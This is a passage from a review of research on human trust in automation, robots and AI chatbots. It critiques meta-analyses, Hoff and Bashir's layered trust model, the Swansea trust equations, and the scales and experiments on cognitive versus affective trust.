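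Hancock, Kessler and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Trust in Robots*, updated the first analysis, keeping its three categories and adding several factors that had since proved significant. According to *Extended Interviews with Stroke Patients Over a Long-Term Rehabilitation*, the robot's factors again had more influence than the user's, but the user's were now significant too. One of the user's factors was satisfaction with the interaction, which depends partly on how well the robot performed, so this result is weak evidence about whether some kinds of people trust robots more than others.

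### AI before language models

*Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Alexandra Kaplan and colleagues, pooled 65 articles on chatbots, robots, automated vehicles, and algorithms that have no body or character. Characteristics of the person, the AI and the context all predicted trust. The significant predictors included the AI's reliability and humanlike qualities, and some were unrelated to how well the AI performed.

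The analysis first appeared online in May 2021, so it can't include studies of ChatGPT. In *Trust in AI*, a talk that July, Hancock (2021) called the rigorous research on the subject "threadbare", especially on teamwork between people and AI and on the effects of context.

Yu had more data, with 120 studies and 592 effect sizes from articles published by April 2023, but none of the studies were on generative AI. The table shows some of the correlations with trust, corrected for measurement error.

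| Antecedent | Samples | Average correlation | 80% credibility interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the AI's information | 23 | 0.37 | 0.04 to 0.70 |
| Humanlike qualities | 27 | 0.32 | 0.00 to 0.64 |
| Transparency | 66 | 0.26 | 0.01 to 0.51 |
| User's propensity to trust | 12 | 0.25 | −0.09 to 0.58 |
| Performance | 68 | 0.24 | −0.09 to 0.56 |
| User's experience with AI | 24 | 0.20 | −0.14 to 0.54 |
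| Risk of the task | 18 | 0.03 | −0.23 to 0.29 |
| User's age | 22 | −0.01 | −0.14 to 0.12 |

Performance no longer ranks first, but there isn't enough evidence to conclude that seeming human matters more than working well. The confidence intervals for performance and humanlike qualities overlap, and leaving out one extreme study lowers the figure for humanlike qualities to 0.28. Yu also counted both the accuracy experimenters gave a system and the usefulness people perceived in it as performance.

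The largest correlation, 0.70, was between trust and how capable users thought the AI was. Perceived ability accounts for about half the variance in trust, while the AI's actual performance accounts for 6%. Part of this gap may exist because people don't notice how well a system is performing. Another part probably exists because asking users whether an AI is capable is close to asking whether they trust it.

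Some of the other large correlations have weak evidence behind them. Users' ability to understand the AI's output correlated with trust at 0.51, but in only three samples with 410 people in total, and the confidence interval runs from −0.14 to 1.16. (A correlation can't exceed 1, so the upper end only shows how imprecise the estimate is.) Similarity between the user and the AI correlated with trust at 0.46 in four samples, which was not significant either. Liking technology in general correlated with trust at 0.65, but results varied widely across the eight samples. Results for personality traits come from only five or six samples each, apart from conscientiousness, which had 13 samples and no significant relation to trust.

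### Assistants and chatbots

*A Meta-Analysis of Key Influencing Factors and Their Effects on User Trust* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pooled 65 articles on AI assistants that people can talk or write to. The articles were published between 2015 and July 2024 and covered 44,803 participants. The correlations with trust were 0.45 for social influence, 0.44 for social presence (the feeling of being with someone), 0.43 for performance, 0.42 for usefulness, 0.32 for ease of use, 0.28 for humanlike qualities and −0.34 for perceived risk.

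So the position of performance relative to humanlike qualities depends on which analysis one consults:

| Analysis | Performance | Humanlike qualities | User's characteristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hancock and colleagues, robots | 0.34 | 0.03 (all attributes) | 0.09 |
| Schaefer and colleagues, automation | 0.41 (all automation factors) | not separate | 0.16 |
| Yu, AI | 0.24 | 0.32 | −0.01 for age, 0.25 for propensity to trust |
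| Zhang and colleagues, AI assistants | 0.43 | 0.28 | not included |

Performance matters more in two of the three analyses that measured both factors. In Yu's analysis, age and gender hardly matter, but general attitudes do. Finer comparisons would be unwise because the researchers defined the categories differently.

They also calculated correlations differently. When a study reported only a path coefficient, Zhang and colleagues converted it to a correlation by multiplying it by 0.98 and adding 0.05, or subtracting 0.05 if it was negative. But a path coefficient depends on which other variables are in the model. The online shopping study had two path coefficients from familiarity to trust, −0.01 and 0.49, both based on the same students' answers. The formula would convert them to correlations of −0.06 and 0.53.

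In *Bridging the trust gap*, Gupta and Chauhan (2026) compare trust in chatbots across cultures, using 40 publications up to December 2024. A chatbot's humanlike qualities affected trust more in Eastern cultures, while its usefulness affected trust more in Western ones. Ease of use mattered more in cultures that are less comfortable with uncertainty. These differences could explain some of the disagreement between earlier studies, many of which recruited people in a single country.

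Both analyses cover the first years of ChatGPT, and Zhang and colleagues used "generative AI" as a search term, so they may well include studies of language models. But these would be mixed with studies of older voice assistants and customer service bots. Both teams compared cultures, and Zhang and colleagues also compared uses, but neither team separated language models from earlier technology. The correlation of 0.43 for performance may therefore be too high or too low for ChatGPT.

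### Explanations and distrust

Lee and See expected people to trust a system partly because they understand its process. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explaining an AI's decisions and trust, which agrees with Yu's figure of 0.26 for transparency. Explanations help, but much less than one might expect given how often people recommend them as the way to earn trust.

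Explanations can also increase undeserved trust in a system. Atf and Lewis describe an experiment in which explanations increased trust in a model's predictions more when the claims it assessed were false than when they were true. They also describe a project in Vienna in which residents used a carbon footprint calculator. Detailed accounts of the calculation made little difference to them. They trusted the tool largely because they believed researchers, not a profit-seeking company, had made it. In Lee and See's terms, this is trust based on purpose.

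The studies mostly concern AI that classifies or predicts, not generative AI. A language model can write a convincing explanation that doesn't match how it reached its answer, so its explanations could affect trust differently.

*Dark Side of Artificial Intelligence* reports a meta-analysis of 30 studies, with 109,758 participants in total, on what makes consumers distrust AI services. It compared social, emotional, and ethical risks, risks to privacy and security, and the risk of poor performance. Ethical risks and risks to privacy and security predicted distrust best, which in turn predicted resistance to using AI. The analysis covers AI services in general and gives no separate result for language models.

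This ranking differs from the one for trust, where performance is usually near the top. The difference would make sense if trust and distrust are separate attitudes, as some questionnaire studies suggest. A customer may trust a bank's chatbot to answer correctly but distrust what the bank does with her questions. However, the studies of distrust covered consumer services, while those of trust included robots and cars, so the difference could also come from the setting. To find out which explanation is right, researchers would have to ask the same users of one system about both trust and distrust.

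### Whether the studies measured the same thing

Averaging results across studies makes sense only if the studies measured roughly the same attitude. *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model* (Razin and Feigh, 2023) compares the most cited and best validated questionnaires on trust in automation and robots. The questionnaires use different definitions of trust, and many researchers still write their own because there is no agreed standard.

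Razin and Feigh nevertheless think the field is converging. They matched terms across questionnaires, since two teams may use different words for the same factor, and then pooled studies that estimated how the factors affect one another. In their view, the questionnaires measure parts of a single psychological structure.

This is encouraging for the questionnaires they selected, but many of the pooled studies used cruder measures. Even the well-known Jian and Chancey questionnaires are only weakly related. Consistent answers don't show that a questionnaire measures trust, because people could also answer ten questions about whether a robot is pleasant consistently. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of consistency, should be at least 0.7 for a new scale, but according to Razin and Feigh, a value above about 0.95 suggests that the questions merely repeat one another.

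In Yu's data, the results varied with how studies defined trust. Trust's correlation with the AI's performance was 0.28 when studies measured trust as an attitude and 0.14 when they measured it as behaviour, such as following the AI's advice. Older people expressed slightly less trust than younger ones (−0.06) but showed more in their behaviour (0.13). The figure of about zero for age is an average of these two correlations and describes neither. The differences between attitude and behaviour were not statistically significant, so they are suggestive at best.

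### Self-reports and missing studies

Nearly all the studies in the 2011 analysis measured trust by asking people once, after they had interacted with a robot. When the same person also rates the robot's performance, the correlation between the two ratings may be too high, as in the adoption surveys. Experimenters avoid this by setting the performance themselves. Yu found an average correlation between performance and trust of 0.36 in correlational studies (13% of the variance) but 0.15 in experiments (2%).

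Shared self-reports could explain this gap, but experimenters may also have compared systems that were too similar. Comparing 80% with 90% accuracy will show a weaker effect than comparing across the range of good and bad systems people use in daily life.

Publication bias is another reason to expect inflated averages. Journals are more likely to publish significant results, and in a study of 50 people a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant. If the true correlation were 0.10 and only significant positive results were published, the average in a meta-analysis of such studies would be above 0.28. The search for the 2011 analysis also covered dissertations and army reports, which reduces this problem. Kaplan and colleagues accepted only peer-reviewed journal articles and conference papers.

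Zhang and colleagues looked for publication bias in two ways and found no sign of it. They plotted each study's result against its precision, since bias tends to leave a gap where small studies with weak results should be. But their studies all cluster at the precise end of the plot, where such a gap is unlikely to appear. They also calculated how many missing studies with no effect would make each average statistically insignificant, and the number was large. The true correlations are therefore unlikely to be zero, but they could still be much smaller than the published ones.

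### What the results mean for the models

The pooled results support the claim that people trust machines they think work well. This doesn't favor one model over another, because all three predict it. Muir's model does so through competence, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's through ability, and Lee and See's through performance.

In Yu's analysis, trust correlated with ability at 0.70, benevolence at 0.27 and integrity at 0.20. In Colquitt and colleagues' workplace data, all three correlations were between 0.62 and 0.67. This difference favours models in which trust in a machine depends mainly on what it can do. However, the studies Yu analysed were about AI before ChatGPT, and users may think more about the intentions of something that talks to them. Simple correlations also can't show what each quality adds once the other two are known.

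Social influence had a correlation of 0.57 with trust in Yu's analysis, with a credibility interval from 0.44 to 0.71. Adoption models include social influence as a cause of the intention to use a technology, and Lee and See expected reputation and gossip to affect trust, so both can explain the result. The correlation could also arise if people who trust an AI assume that their friends approve of it.

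These meta-analyses can't test several of the trust models' most distinctive predictions. A single rating can't show whether faith comes before predictability, how slowly trust recovers after a fault, or whether trust is more fragile when it has only one basis. Lee and Moray's rule concerns the difference between one person's trust and self-confidence, which researchers can't calculate from separate averages of the two.

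The averages also can't show whether trust was appropriate. Hancock pointed out that his group's model could be used to increase trust even in malevolent systems. Few of the studies Yu collected measured the effects of trust, but in those that measured people's performance, more trust in the AI correlated with worse performance (−0.38 on average). This could happen if the people who trusted the AI most also followed it when it was wrong.

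## Hoff and Bashir's three layers of trust, from 2015

Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir sorted the causes of trust into three layers: the person's lasting tendencies, the circumstances, and what the person knows about the system. They were trying to explain why experiments disagree. For example, people may trust a warning system in one experiment and ignore a similar one in another, which an average correlation can't explain.

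Hoff and Bashir (2015) based their model on a review of 127 studies, reported in 101 papers from January 2002 to June 2013. They included only experiments in which people used an automated system to achieve a goal, so they left out the kind of survey behind most adoption models. Each study also had to relate trust, or a behaviour connected with trust, to another variable. Some of the findings therefore concern reliance rather than trust as an attitude.

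The experiments cover a narrow range of machines. Drawing on the review, *Does the domain of technology impact user trust?* (Pak, Rovira and colleagues, 2016) reports that 31 of the 127 studies tested aids for identifying targets in combat and 11 tested programs that look for weapons in luggage. The automation selected or recommended a decision in 95 studies and carried out an action in only five.

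### What each layer contains

Suppose an airport screener starts work with a program that marks possible weapons in X-ray images. Her dispositional trust is her lasting tendency to trust automation of any kind. Hoff and Bashir trace it to culture, age, gender and personality.

Her situational trust depends on the circumstances. Some of these are external, such as her workload, the difficulty of the task, the risks of a mistake and the complexity of the program. Others are internal but vary with the situation, such as her mood, her self-confidence, her knowledge of the subject and how much attention she can spare. (Lee and Moray's rule compares self-confidence with trust, whereas Hoff and Bashir count it among the causes of trust.)

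Learned trust comes from what she knows about this program or ones like it, and Hoff and Bashir divide it in two. Initial learned trust is the trust she has before her first shift with the program, based on its reputation, her experience of similar technology and her understanding of how it works. Dynamic learned trust changes as she watches the program find weapons, miss them or mark an umbrella by mistake. It depends on how reliable, predictable and useful the program seems, and on the kind and timing of its errors.

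More experience of similar technology doesn't always mean more initial trust. *A Three-Layered Framework for Estimating Human Trust in Robots During Repeated Interactions*, by Alzahrani, Robinson and Ahmad, describes online surveys about automated cars and medical systems in which people more familiar with automation trusted it less, possibly because they knew more about its limits.

Marsh and Dibben had already proposed a similar three-part division of trust in 2003, according to *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*. Hoff and Bashir, who had presented *A theoretical model for trust in automated systems* in 2013, used their layers to organize a decade of experiments.

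### Why design acts through perceived performance

In Hoff and Bashir's model, a system's design affects dynamic learned trust less directly than its performance does. Appearance, ease of use, communication style, transparency and the user's level of control all affect how well the system seems to perform, which in turn affects trust. For example, two versions of the luggage program might be equally accurate, but one flashes a red light while the other outlines the suspicious shape. When the second mistakenly outlines an umbrella handle, the screener can see why, and may think it more dependable than the first.

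Experiments by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, summarized in *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis*, show how far people's impressions of an automated aid can differ from its performance. People who had used an aid tended to disuse it even when it did better than they did. The disuse disappeared when they received continuous feedback comparing the aid's results with their own, although the aid's accuracy had not changed.

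The proposed order also implies that a design change affects dynamic learned trust only if it changes how well the system seems to work. This may be too strict, because in Lee and See's account a display can affect trust directly through feeling. A screener might trust a program more because it has a friendly voice, without thinking that it had found more weapons.

### When trust affects reliance

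Hoff and Bashir name four conditions that influence how strongly trust affects reliance: the complexity of the automation, the novelty of the situation, the person's ability to compare automated with manual performance, and their freedom to decide.

The first two follow from Lee and See's view that trust guides people when they can't fully understand the automation. Someone who knows exactly when a simple alarm fails can act on that knowledge and hardly needs trust. If the alarm is complicated or the situation is new to her, she has less knowledge to act on.

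The ability to compare matters because a screener who never learns how many weapons she misses on her own can't tell whether the program would do better, however much she trusts it. Freedom is the most obvious condition, because if the airport requires her to open every bag the program marks, her trust can't affect which bags she opens. Linda Winthrop, the bank analyst in Zuboff's study who distrusted the computer system but had to take her data from it, was in much the same position.

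These conditions could help explain why the correlation between trust and use varies so much across studies. But researchers seldom measure them, so for most published correlations this explanation remains a guess.

### Whether disposition fades with experience

If the layers work as Hoff and Bashir describe, a person's disposition to trust should matter less as they gain experience with a system. Mayer and colleagues predicted the same for trust between people.

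Stephanie Merritt and Daniel Ilgen had tested part of this in 2008. They asked 255 students to look for weapons in X-ray images of luggage with help from an automated aid, and gave them the same six questions about trust before and after they used it. The first answers reflected dispositional trust, while the later ones reflected what Merritt and Ilgen called history-based trust, and the two sets were related differently to other variables. According to *Trusting Robocop*, dispositional trust and extraversion were related to trust in the aid particularly early on.

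Disposition still mattered, however, because students with different personalities saw the same aid differently even when its characteristics were constant. Their perceptions of the aid accounted for 52% of the variance in trust beyond what its actual characteristics explained. Some of that 52% probably reflects overlap between the questions about perceptions and those about trust. But if disposition affects how people see an aid, it can keep affecting their trust long after the first session.

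*Measuring the Propensity to Trust in Automated Technology* (2024) presents a short questionnaire for measuring dispositional trust, tested online with 669 people and again in a second sample. The propensity to trust automated technology was more strongly related to technology-related outcomes than the propensity to trust other people, and it improved predictions beyond those from basic personality traits. Answers were also reliable when people retook the questionnaire, as they should be if the tendency lasts.

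However, the paper also adopts the view that people's propensity to trust technology comes partly from their history with it. Someone may trust machines in general because navigation apps have given her good directions for ten years. Her dispositional trust is then partly learned trust that has spread from particular systems to all of them, and the boundary between the two layers depends on how far back in her history one looks.

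Miller, Kraus and colleagues (2021), in *More Than a Feeling*, also found a link between disposition and circumstances. A humanoid household robot approached participants twice in a laboratory, and the participants reported their anxiety, their trust and how close they were comfortable letting it come. The results supported a distinction between dispositional, initial and dynamic learned trust. But the propensity to trust automation affected initial trust partly through the anxiety people felt at the time, which Hoff and Bashir would count as a situational factor. The layers therefore don't act independently, since a lasting trait can affect trust by changing a person's mood.

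Learned trust can change a lot while disposition stays the same. In *The Development of Overtrust*, participants went on a simulated 28-day jungle trip while a robot fed their pet. Their average trust, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose from 5.0 at the start to 7.2, 7.5 and 7.8 after the first three weeks, then fell to 3.4 when the robot malfunctioned in the fourth. More than half of the gain came in the first week, as one would expect if early evidence counts most. The averages don't show whether people with a high propensity to trust lost more or less trust than the others.

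Disposition may also affect how people's trust changes as they learn about a system. *Trust Dynamics in Human-Autonomy Interaction* (2024) sorted people into types by how their trust changed over time, then predicted each person's type from personal characteristics with 70% accuracy. How good this is depends on how many people are of each type, because if 60% belonged to one type, guessing that type for everyone would be right 60% of the time. If the result holds, two people who start with equal trust and see the same errors may end up with very different levels of trust.

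### Whether circumstances change trust in the same system

The situational layer implies that a person will trust the same system differently in different circumstances. Pak and colleagues came close to testing this. They suspected that findings from military and industrial systems might not apply to consumer products, so they wrote 16 short scenarios about everyday technology. The scenarios covered four domains (consumer electronics, banking, transport and health). In each, the automation gave information or made a decision, and did so well or badly.

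In one scenario, a pacemaker correctly adjusts a woman's heart rate when she reads or exercises. In another, a rancher programs a weather radio to warn him of storms within 15 miles so that he can bring in his horses, but the radio goes off for a storm more than 500 miles away. The nearly 150 participants were cadets at the US Military Academy, civilian students, and older adults with an average age of about 70. Pak and colleagues expected the cadets to trust automation more than the students did, and to lose less trust when it failed, because military training stresses following rules and procedures.

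Trust depended on a combination of domain, reliability, type of automation and group. A difference between cadets and students in one domain therefore may not appear in another, and the effect of a failure may depend on what failed and who hears about it. This makes it hard to apply results from combat aids to banking apps.

However, the participants judged different systems in different domains. A pacemaker and a weather radio differ in what they do and in what happens if they fail, and those differences, rather than the domain itself, may explain the results. Participants also only read about the technology, so the study wouldn't have met Hoff and Bashir's own criteria for inclusion. And a single success or failure in a story is a weak substitute for the reliability people discover through use.

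An earlier study from Swansea University, which Alzahrani and colleagues summarize, comes closer to testing the prediction because risk varied while people played a game with a robot. Participants showed more distrust when they perceived a higher risk. But the researchers inferred distrust from behaviour, so the risk may have changed participants' reliance without changing their trust.

### The layers as equations

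The Swansea group has also turned the three layers into a mathematical model. Alzahrani and Ahmad (2025), in *The Architecture of Trust*, measure dispositional trust (DT) and situational trust (ST) with questionnaires, on a scale from 0 to 1, and take the average as the starting level:

T(0) = (DT + ST) / 2

After each interaction, trust moves a quarter of the way towards the quality of the latest experience, E:

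T(t + 1) = T(t) + 0.25 × [E(t) − T(t)]

This has the same form as Gao and Lee's equation for the inertia of trust, with experience in place of belief. It also gives the exact rate at which the effect of disposition fades. Suppose two people have dispositional trust of 0.9 and 0.3, and both have situational trust of 0.6. Their initial trust is 0.75 and 0.45, a gap of 0.30. If they have identical experiences, the gap shrinks by a quarter with each interaction, to about 0.09 after four and 0.03 after eight.

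Alzahrani and Ahmad assumed this pattern. They gave disposition and situation equal weights because both precede the interaction, and chose the learning rate of 0.25 after trying four values in pilot studies. They used the same rate for everyone, which would be wrong if personal characteristics affect how trust develops.

To test the model, they had people play a card-matching game over four sessions with advice from a small humanoid robot. The rounds grew from 9 to 15 pairs of cards, flips were limited, and 20% of the robot's advice was wrong. Risk in the game rose as players used up their flips and fell as fewer wrong pairings remained. For example, with five pairs left, 40 of the 45 possible pairings are wrong, so a player who has used half her flips faces a risk of 40/45 × 0.5, or about 0.44.

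The model's trust scores rose from the first session to the last, and participants' trust ratings predicted the scores. The ratings had not predicted the scores in the group's previous model, which started everyone at 0.5. Alzahrani and colleagues report that the refined model did significantly better, but they changed several things at once, including the starting level and the treatment of risk, so it's hard to tell which change helped.

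The test is also partly circular, because the model takes situational trust from a scale of trust perceptions, and the main evidence for the model is that trust perception scores predict its output. The strong correlation between situational and learned trust has the same weakness, because situational trust makes up half of the starting level of learned trust.

The formula for experience is a more serious problem. Leaving aside a penalty for unexpected numbers of failures, it is:

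E = 1 − average of |P × C − C × R|

P is the robot's performance, C is the participant's control and R is the risk, each between 0 and 1. When the participant has control (C = 1), the experience E depends on how closely performance matches risk. At high risk, good advice gives an experience of 1 and bad advice gives 0, as it should. But at no risk, good advice gives 0 and bad advice gives 1. The penalty can reduce the score for an unexpected failure at no risk to 0, but that only makes it equal to the score for a success. The risk is zero at the start of a round because no flips have been used, so good advice at that point would lower the modelled trust, although few people would react that way.

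### A classification or a theory

The Swansea researchers had to invent the weights because Hoff and Bashir's model sorts the causes of trust but doesn't specify how strong each one is or how they combine. Suppose the airport screener generally trusts machines, is tired, has heard good things about the program and has just seen it miss a knife. The model identifies all four influences, but it can't predict whether she will trust the program more or less than she did last week.

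Hoff and Bashir's classification does suit their aim, which was to bring existing findings together and guide further research. If people lose trust in an unreliable aid in one experiment but not in another, researchers can use the layers to list differences to check, such as the participants' workload or what they had heard about the aid. Without the layers, they would have trouble drawing up that list from 127 separate studies.

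The defence is more useful for planning a study than for explaining its result. Any two experiments differ in some factor on the list, so the model can accommodate almost any disagreement between them. Its categories are also loose enough for researchers to apply them differently. Pak and colleagues use "internal" for factors such as age and culture, which affect dispositional trust, while Hoff and Bashir's diagram uses it for situational factors such as mood. Jieun Lee points out that disposition also shapes how dependable a system seems, a judgement the diagram places under dynamic learned trust.

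Meta-analyses give a rough idea of how strong some of the factors are. In Yu's data, trust was related to people's propensity to trust but almost unrelated to the risk of the task. An average near zero could mean that risk hardly matters, or that it increases trust in some people and reduces it in others. To tell which, researchers would have to measure people's disposition first, then vary both the risk and the system's reliability over several sessions with the same people. The experiment could also show whether disposition affects only where trust starts, as in the Swansea equations, or also how quickly it changes.

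## Cognitive and affective trust in humanlike and conversational AI

Hoff and Bashir's layers describe where a person's trust comes from, while other researchers classify trust by what it is based on. A user may trust a chatbot because its answers have usually been right (cognitive trust) or because it seems to care about her (affective trust). The sociologists Lewis and Weigert drew this distinction for trust between people in 1985. McAllister (1995), in *Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations*, developed a questionnaire to measure both kinds, which many later studies borrowed.

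### Competence and care among managers

McAllister surveyed 194 managers and professionals through a business school in southern California. Each rated a colleague from another department on 11 statements. Six measured cognitive trust, such as whether the colleague's track record gave any reason to doubt their competence. The other five measured affective trust, such as whether both people would feel a loss if one of them was transferred.

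McAllister expected the two kinds of trust to have different causes. Cognitive trust would come from a colleague's reliable work, professional credentials and similar ethnic background. Affective trust would come from frequent contact and from help the colleague chose to give, since help required by a job is poor evidence that someone cares. He also thought affective trust needed some cognitive trust first, because a manager who doubts a colleague's reliability may see the colleague's kindness as an attempt to win favour.

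As predicted, affective trust was higher when the two people had more contact (path coefficient 0.22), when the colleague gave more friendly help (0.24) and when cognitive trust was higher (0.63). None of the three expected causes of cognitive trust had a detectable effect. This may be because the colleagues rated their own reliability and gave themselves an average of 6.2 out of 7, which left little variation that could explain differences in cognitive trust.

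Managers with more affective trust were more likely to notice when the colleague was in difficulty (0.36) and to help. McAllister also expected managers with more cognitive trust to check the colleague's work less and make fewer backup plans. He couldn't test this, because the answers about checking were statistically indistinguishable from those showing low cognitive trust. Some of this overlap came from the questionnaire, which included a statement about monitoring the colleague more closely among its measures of cognitive trust.

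The best evidence that the two kinds differ comes from what other people reported. McAllister asked the colleagues about their contact with the manager and the help they gave, and asked a supervisor to rate the colleagues' performance. The correlations with the manager's trust were:

| Report from someone else | Cognitive trust | Affective trust |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's rating of the colleague's performance | 0.40 | 0.18 |
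| Colleague's account of friendly help given | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| Colleague's account of how often they interact | 0.19 | 0.39 |

The managers' two trust ratings correlated at 0.63, but cognitive trust was related to outside reports of performance, and affective trust to outside reports of help and contact. If both ratings had reflected only a general good opinion of the colleague, they should have been related to these reports in much the same way.

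### How much emotion affective trust contains

Affective trust is a kind of trust, whereas the affective process in Lee and See's model is a way feelings can shape any kind of trust. For example, a driver's alarm when her car brakes late may reduce her cognitive trust, which is her confidence in the car's competence. A person may also reason calmly that a colleague cares about her, and so develop affective trust without much emotion.

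Legood, van der Werff and colleagues (2022), in *A Critical Review of the Conceptualization, Operationalization, and Empirical Literature*, argue that McAllister's questionnaire mostly measures beliefs of this second sort. They asked 31 experts in organizational behaviour and psychology to sort the statements from five trust questionnaires as cognitive, affective or something else. The experts judged McAllister's five affective statements to be affective only 43% of the time and cognitive 23% of the time. Based on the counts for each statement, the remaining third of the judgements were in neither category. Twenty-five experts classed the statement about a sense of loss as affective, but only three did so for the statement about being able to talk freely about difficulties at work.

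Legood and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of trust in teams in which cognitive and affective trust correlated at 0.76. In their view, trust is better defined as a single willingness to be vulnerable, with emotions and beliefs among its causes. They mention a proposal to rename affective trust "relationship-based trust".

The criticism applies more to the name "affective trust" than to the distinction between affective and cognitive trust, because believing that someone cares can change what a person does even if she feels little. But researchers can't use these statements to find out whether emotion affects trust. Shirase (2026), in *Emotional Tides in the Sea of Automation*, tested this more directly by inducing emotions in people who worked with an automated aid. The emotions had no significant relation to trust in the aid or reliance on it, while people's general propensity to trust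 strongly predicted their initial trust. This result doesn't support Lee and See's claim about feelings, but it doesn't refute it either, because emotions induced by an experimenter may matter less than those the machine causes, such as the driver's alarm.

### Robots, virtual agents and embedded AI

In 2020 Ella Glikson and Anita Woolley applied the concepts of cognitive and affective trust to AI in a review of about twenty years of research. They sorted AI into three forms. A robot has a physical body. A virtual agent, such as a chatbot, has a name, voice or face but no body. Embedded AI works out of sight inside another product, such as a search engine, so people may not know they are using it.

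Glikson and Woolley linked cognitive trust to the AI's reliability, its transparency and the type of task. People trusted AI more with technical work than with work that calls for social judgement. They linked affective trust, which they call emotional trust, mainly to a humanlike form. Responsive behaviour, such as active listening and reacting to what a person does, seemed to affect both kinds of trust.

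Glikson and Woolley also reported that trust in robots tended to start low and grow as people worked with them, much as trust between people does. Trust in virtual agents and embedded AI tended to start high and fall with experience. They acknowledged that most of the evidence came from short experiments with small samples, which can't show what happens over months of use. Their review also predates ChatGPT.

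McAllister's account of affective trust doesn't easily explain why a humanlike form would produce it. In that account, help is a sign of care only if the helper chose to give it. A chatbot that asks a user how she slept does so because a company trained it to, and a humanlike face isn't evidence of care either. Either users don't hold machines to this standard, or they feel something weaker than affective trust and may just find a friendly machine pleasant.

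### Measuring both kinds of trust in AI

Several of McAllister's statements make little sense for a machine. For example, two colleagues can both feel a loss when one of them leaves, but most users wouldn't say this of themselves and a chatbot. *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (Shang, Hsieh and Shah, 2024) therefore introduces a scale on which users mark a point between two opposite adjectives, such as "unreliable" and "reliable" or "apathetic" and "empathetic".

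Shang and colleagues started with 33 pairs. In an online survey, 151 Americans each read two short scenarios about a human or AI assistant and rated the assistant on every pair. The scenarios covered medical diagnosis, self-driving taxis, personal training and tutoring. The ratings formed two factors. The researchers removed six pairs, most of which belonged to both factors, and kept 18 for cognitive trust and 9 for affective trust.

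The cognitive and affective factors correlated at 0.78, so they shared about 61% of their variance. Cronbach's alpha was 0.98 for the cognitive pairs and 0.96 for the affective pairs. Razin and Feigh suspect that questions are redundant at values this high, so a much shorter scale would probably work equally well.

Shang and colleagues define affective trust as the perception that the other party is benevolent and disposed to do good. Awkwardly, they removed the word pairs closest to this definition, including "malicious" and "benevolent", "harmful" and "well-intentioned", and "insincere" and "sincere", because those pairs failed to separate affective trust from cognitive trust. One remaining pair, "self-serving" and "altruistic", is about motives, but most of the others describe a manner, with words like "caring", "cordial" and "patient", so a skilled deceiver would score well on nearly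 all of them.

Honesty and fairness fell under the cognitive factor, but the 2022 study that divided trust in AI into human-like and functionality trust grouped integrity with benevolence, under human-like trust. The boundary between the two kinds of trust seems to depend on which words researchers give participants.

Shang and colleagues report that a second analysis confirmed the two factors, but this probably wasn't an independent test, because they seem to have reused the survey answers that had suggested the factors. They present the analysis with the results of an experiment that produced 88 sets of ratings on the final 27 pairs. However, its degrees of freedom, which depend on the number of questions, match the original 33 pairs, and its RMSEA of 0.082 implies about 300 sets of ratings, close to the 302 in the first survey.

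Their last experiment provides better support. Its 168 new participants also answered questions about moral trust, which covered qualities such as being ethical and principled. Cognitive, affective and moral trust formed three factors, though several items overlapped. De Duro's six-item scale for language models also separated cognitive from affective trust in a much larger sample.

The moral factor suggests that trust has more than cognitive and affective components. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) treat trust in AI as a matter of both performance and morality.

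Researchers don't always mean the same thing by the same terms. Ng and Zhang (2025), in *Trust in AI chatbots*, reviewed 40 articles and found inconsistent definitions and measures of trust. Shang and colleagues give an example from research on other kinds of AI, in which one study counted benevolence and integrity as affective trust and another counted them as cognitive trust. The two studies could therefore reach different conclusions about which kind of trust leads people to accept AI, even if users gave identical answers.

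### Warm and competent chatbots

Shang and colleagues also ran two experiments to test how a chatbot's warmth affects trust, which correlations between ratings can't show. Both used conversations written by ChatGPT. In the smaller experiment, 44 people read two conversations in which someone tells a chatbot they have been feeling lonely and asks what to do. One chatbot answered warmly and the other coldly. On seven-point scales, the warm chatbot scored 0.95 points higher for affective trust and 0.80 points higher for cognitive trust.

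Warmth therefore raised people's opinion of the chatbot's competence almost as much as it raised their sense that the chatbot cared. This looks like a halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality spreads to others. But participants may have been right to think the warm chatbot was better at the job, because a cold reply is less helpful to a lonely person.

The larger experiment, with 168 people, varied the two qualities separately. Each participant read one conversation about a Wi-Fi problem and one about a conflict with another person. Depending on the participant's group, the chatbot's answers were meant to inspire high or low cognitive trust, and high or low affective trust. Judging by the published test statistics, competent answers raised cognitive trust by about 1.5 standard deviations, and warm answers raised affective trust by about 1.2.

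Participants also rated their overall trust from 1 to 7. Competent answers raised overall trust by about 2.7 points when the chatbot was cold. Warmth raised it by about 1.7 points when the answers weren't competent, but made little difference when they were.

Shang and colleagues see this as an opportunity to use warmth to calibrate trust when users have trouble judging an AI's competence, but they say designers should do so only with reliable and accurate systems. This condition matters because, in their study, warmth had its largest effect for the chatbot that least deserved trust, and raising trust in that chatbot would make calibration worse.

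The pattern may partly come from the rating scale. Someone who already gives a competent chatbot 6 out of 7 has little room to rate it higher for warmth. Participants read finished conversations and never had to decide whether to act on an answer, so the experiment measured self-reported trust, not reliance.

The experiment also doesn't show which part of a warm manner had the effect. Serik's student literature review, *Linguistic and conversational features of AI chatbots triggering users' trust*, covers politeness, empathy, tone, pronouns and disclaimers, among other features. A language model told to write a caring reply may change most of these at once. A designer who wanted to keep the politeness but drop the pretence of friendship couldn't tell from this experiment how much trust users would lose.

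### Affective trust as a cause of reliance

Rehman (2026), published in *Frontiers in Psychology*, surveyed 345 university-educated adults who had used automated decision aids and found that affective trust strongly predicted their intention to rely on an aid. In the study's path model, accurate and timely output makes an aid seem reliable and responsive. These judgements increase affective trust, as do expectations that the aid will work well and take little effort to use. If the model is right, people's judgements of an aid lead them to rely on it partly by making them feel trust.

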